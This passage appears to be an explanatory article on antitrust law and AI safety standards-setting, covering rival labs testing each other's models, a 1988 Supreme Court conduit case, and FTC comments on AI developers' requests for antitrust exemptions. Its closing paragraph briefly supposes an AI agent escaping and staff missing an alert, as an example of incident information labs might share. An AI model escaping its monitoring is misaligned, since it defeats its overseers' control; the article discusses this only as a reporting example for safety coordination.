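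Competitors might also be good at finding faults in each other's models, since a rival has both the skill to find a weakness and a reason to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate. The agreement would cover only models that customers can already use, not internal ones.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and courts have applied it to standards-setting before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law for this, even though they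 had followed the association's voting rules.

AI developers could do something similar with less effort if they wrote the rules among themselves. They could set a testing requirement that only they could afford, or leave out an issue that affected all of them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he called this his personal opinion and named no company.

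His remarks came after Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, as part of his call to slow down AI development. By October the Trump administration was calling the industry's request "moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the requested exemption as broad and its purpose as a coordinated slowdown.

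A slowdown and a standards body raise different legal questions. An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like what antitrust law exists to prevent, whatever the motive, while an agreement on how to report an incident limits competition much less. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety. The Indian Express reports that some antitrust experts criticised Amodei's proposal on similar grounds, because existing legal doctrines already allow companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risk. Several cited an earlier statement by US authorities that antitrust law lets companies share cybersecurity information.

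Former FTC chair Lina Khan thinks existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. The Monopoly Problem (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, argues that this is probably not enough, because enforcement comes after the harm. Many organisations write standards in advance for things like building materials and electrical products, which suggests that enforcement doesn't work well on its own.

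The legal risk still affects what a standards body learns. A cautious lawyer may tell an engineer to say nothing to competitors about a failed test, even when sharing the result would be legal. Antitrust authorities could help by publishing guidance that names the information developers may exchange, such as how an agent escaped, which alert the staff missed and how they fixed the problem. The permitted information would not include prices, release dates or plans for training the next model.
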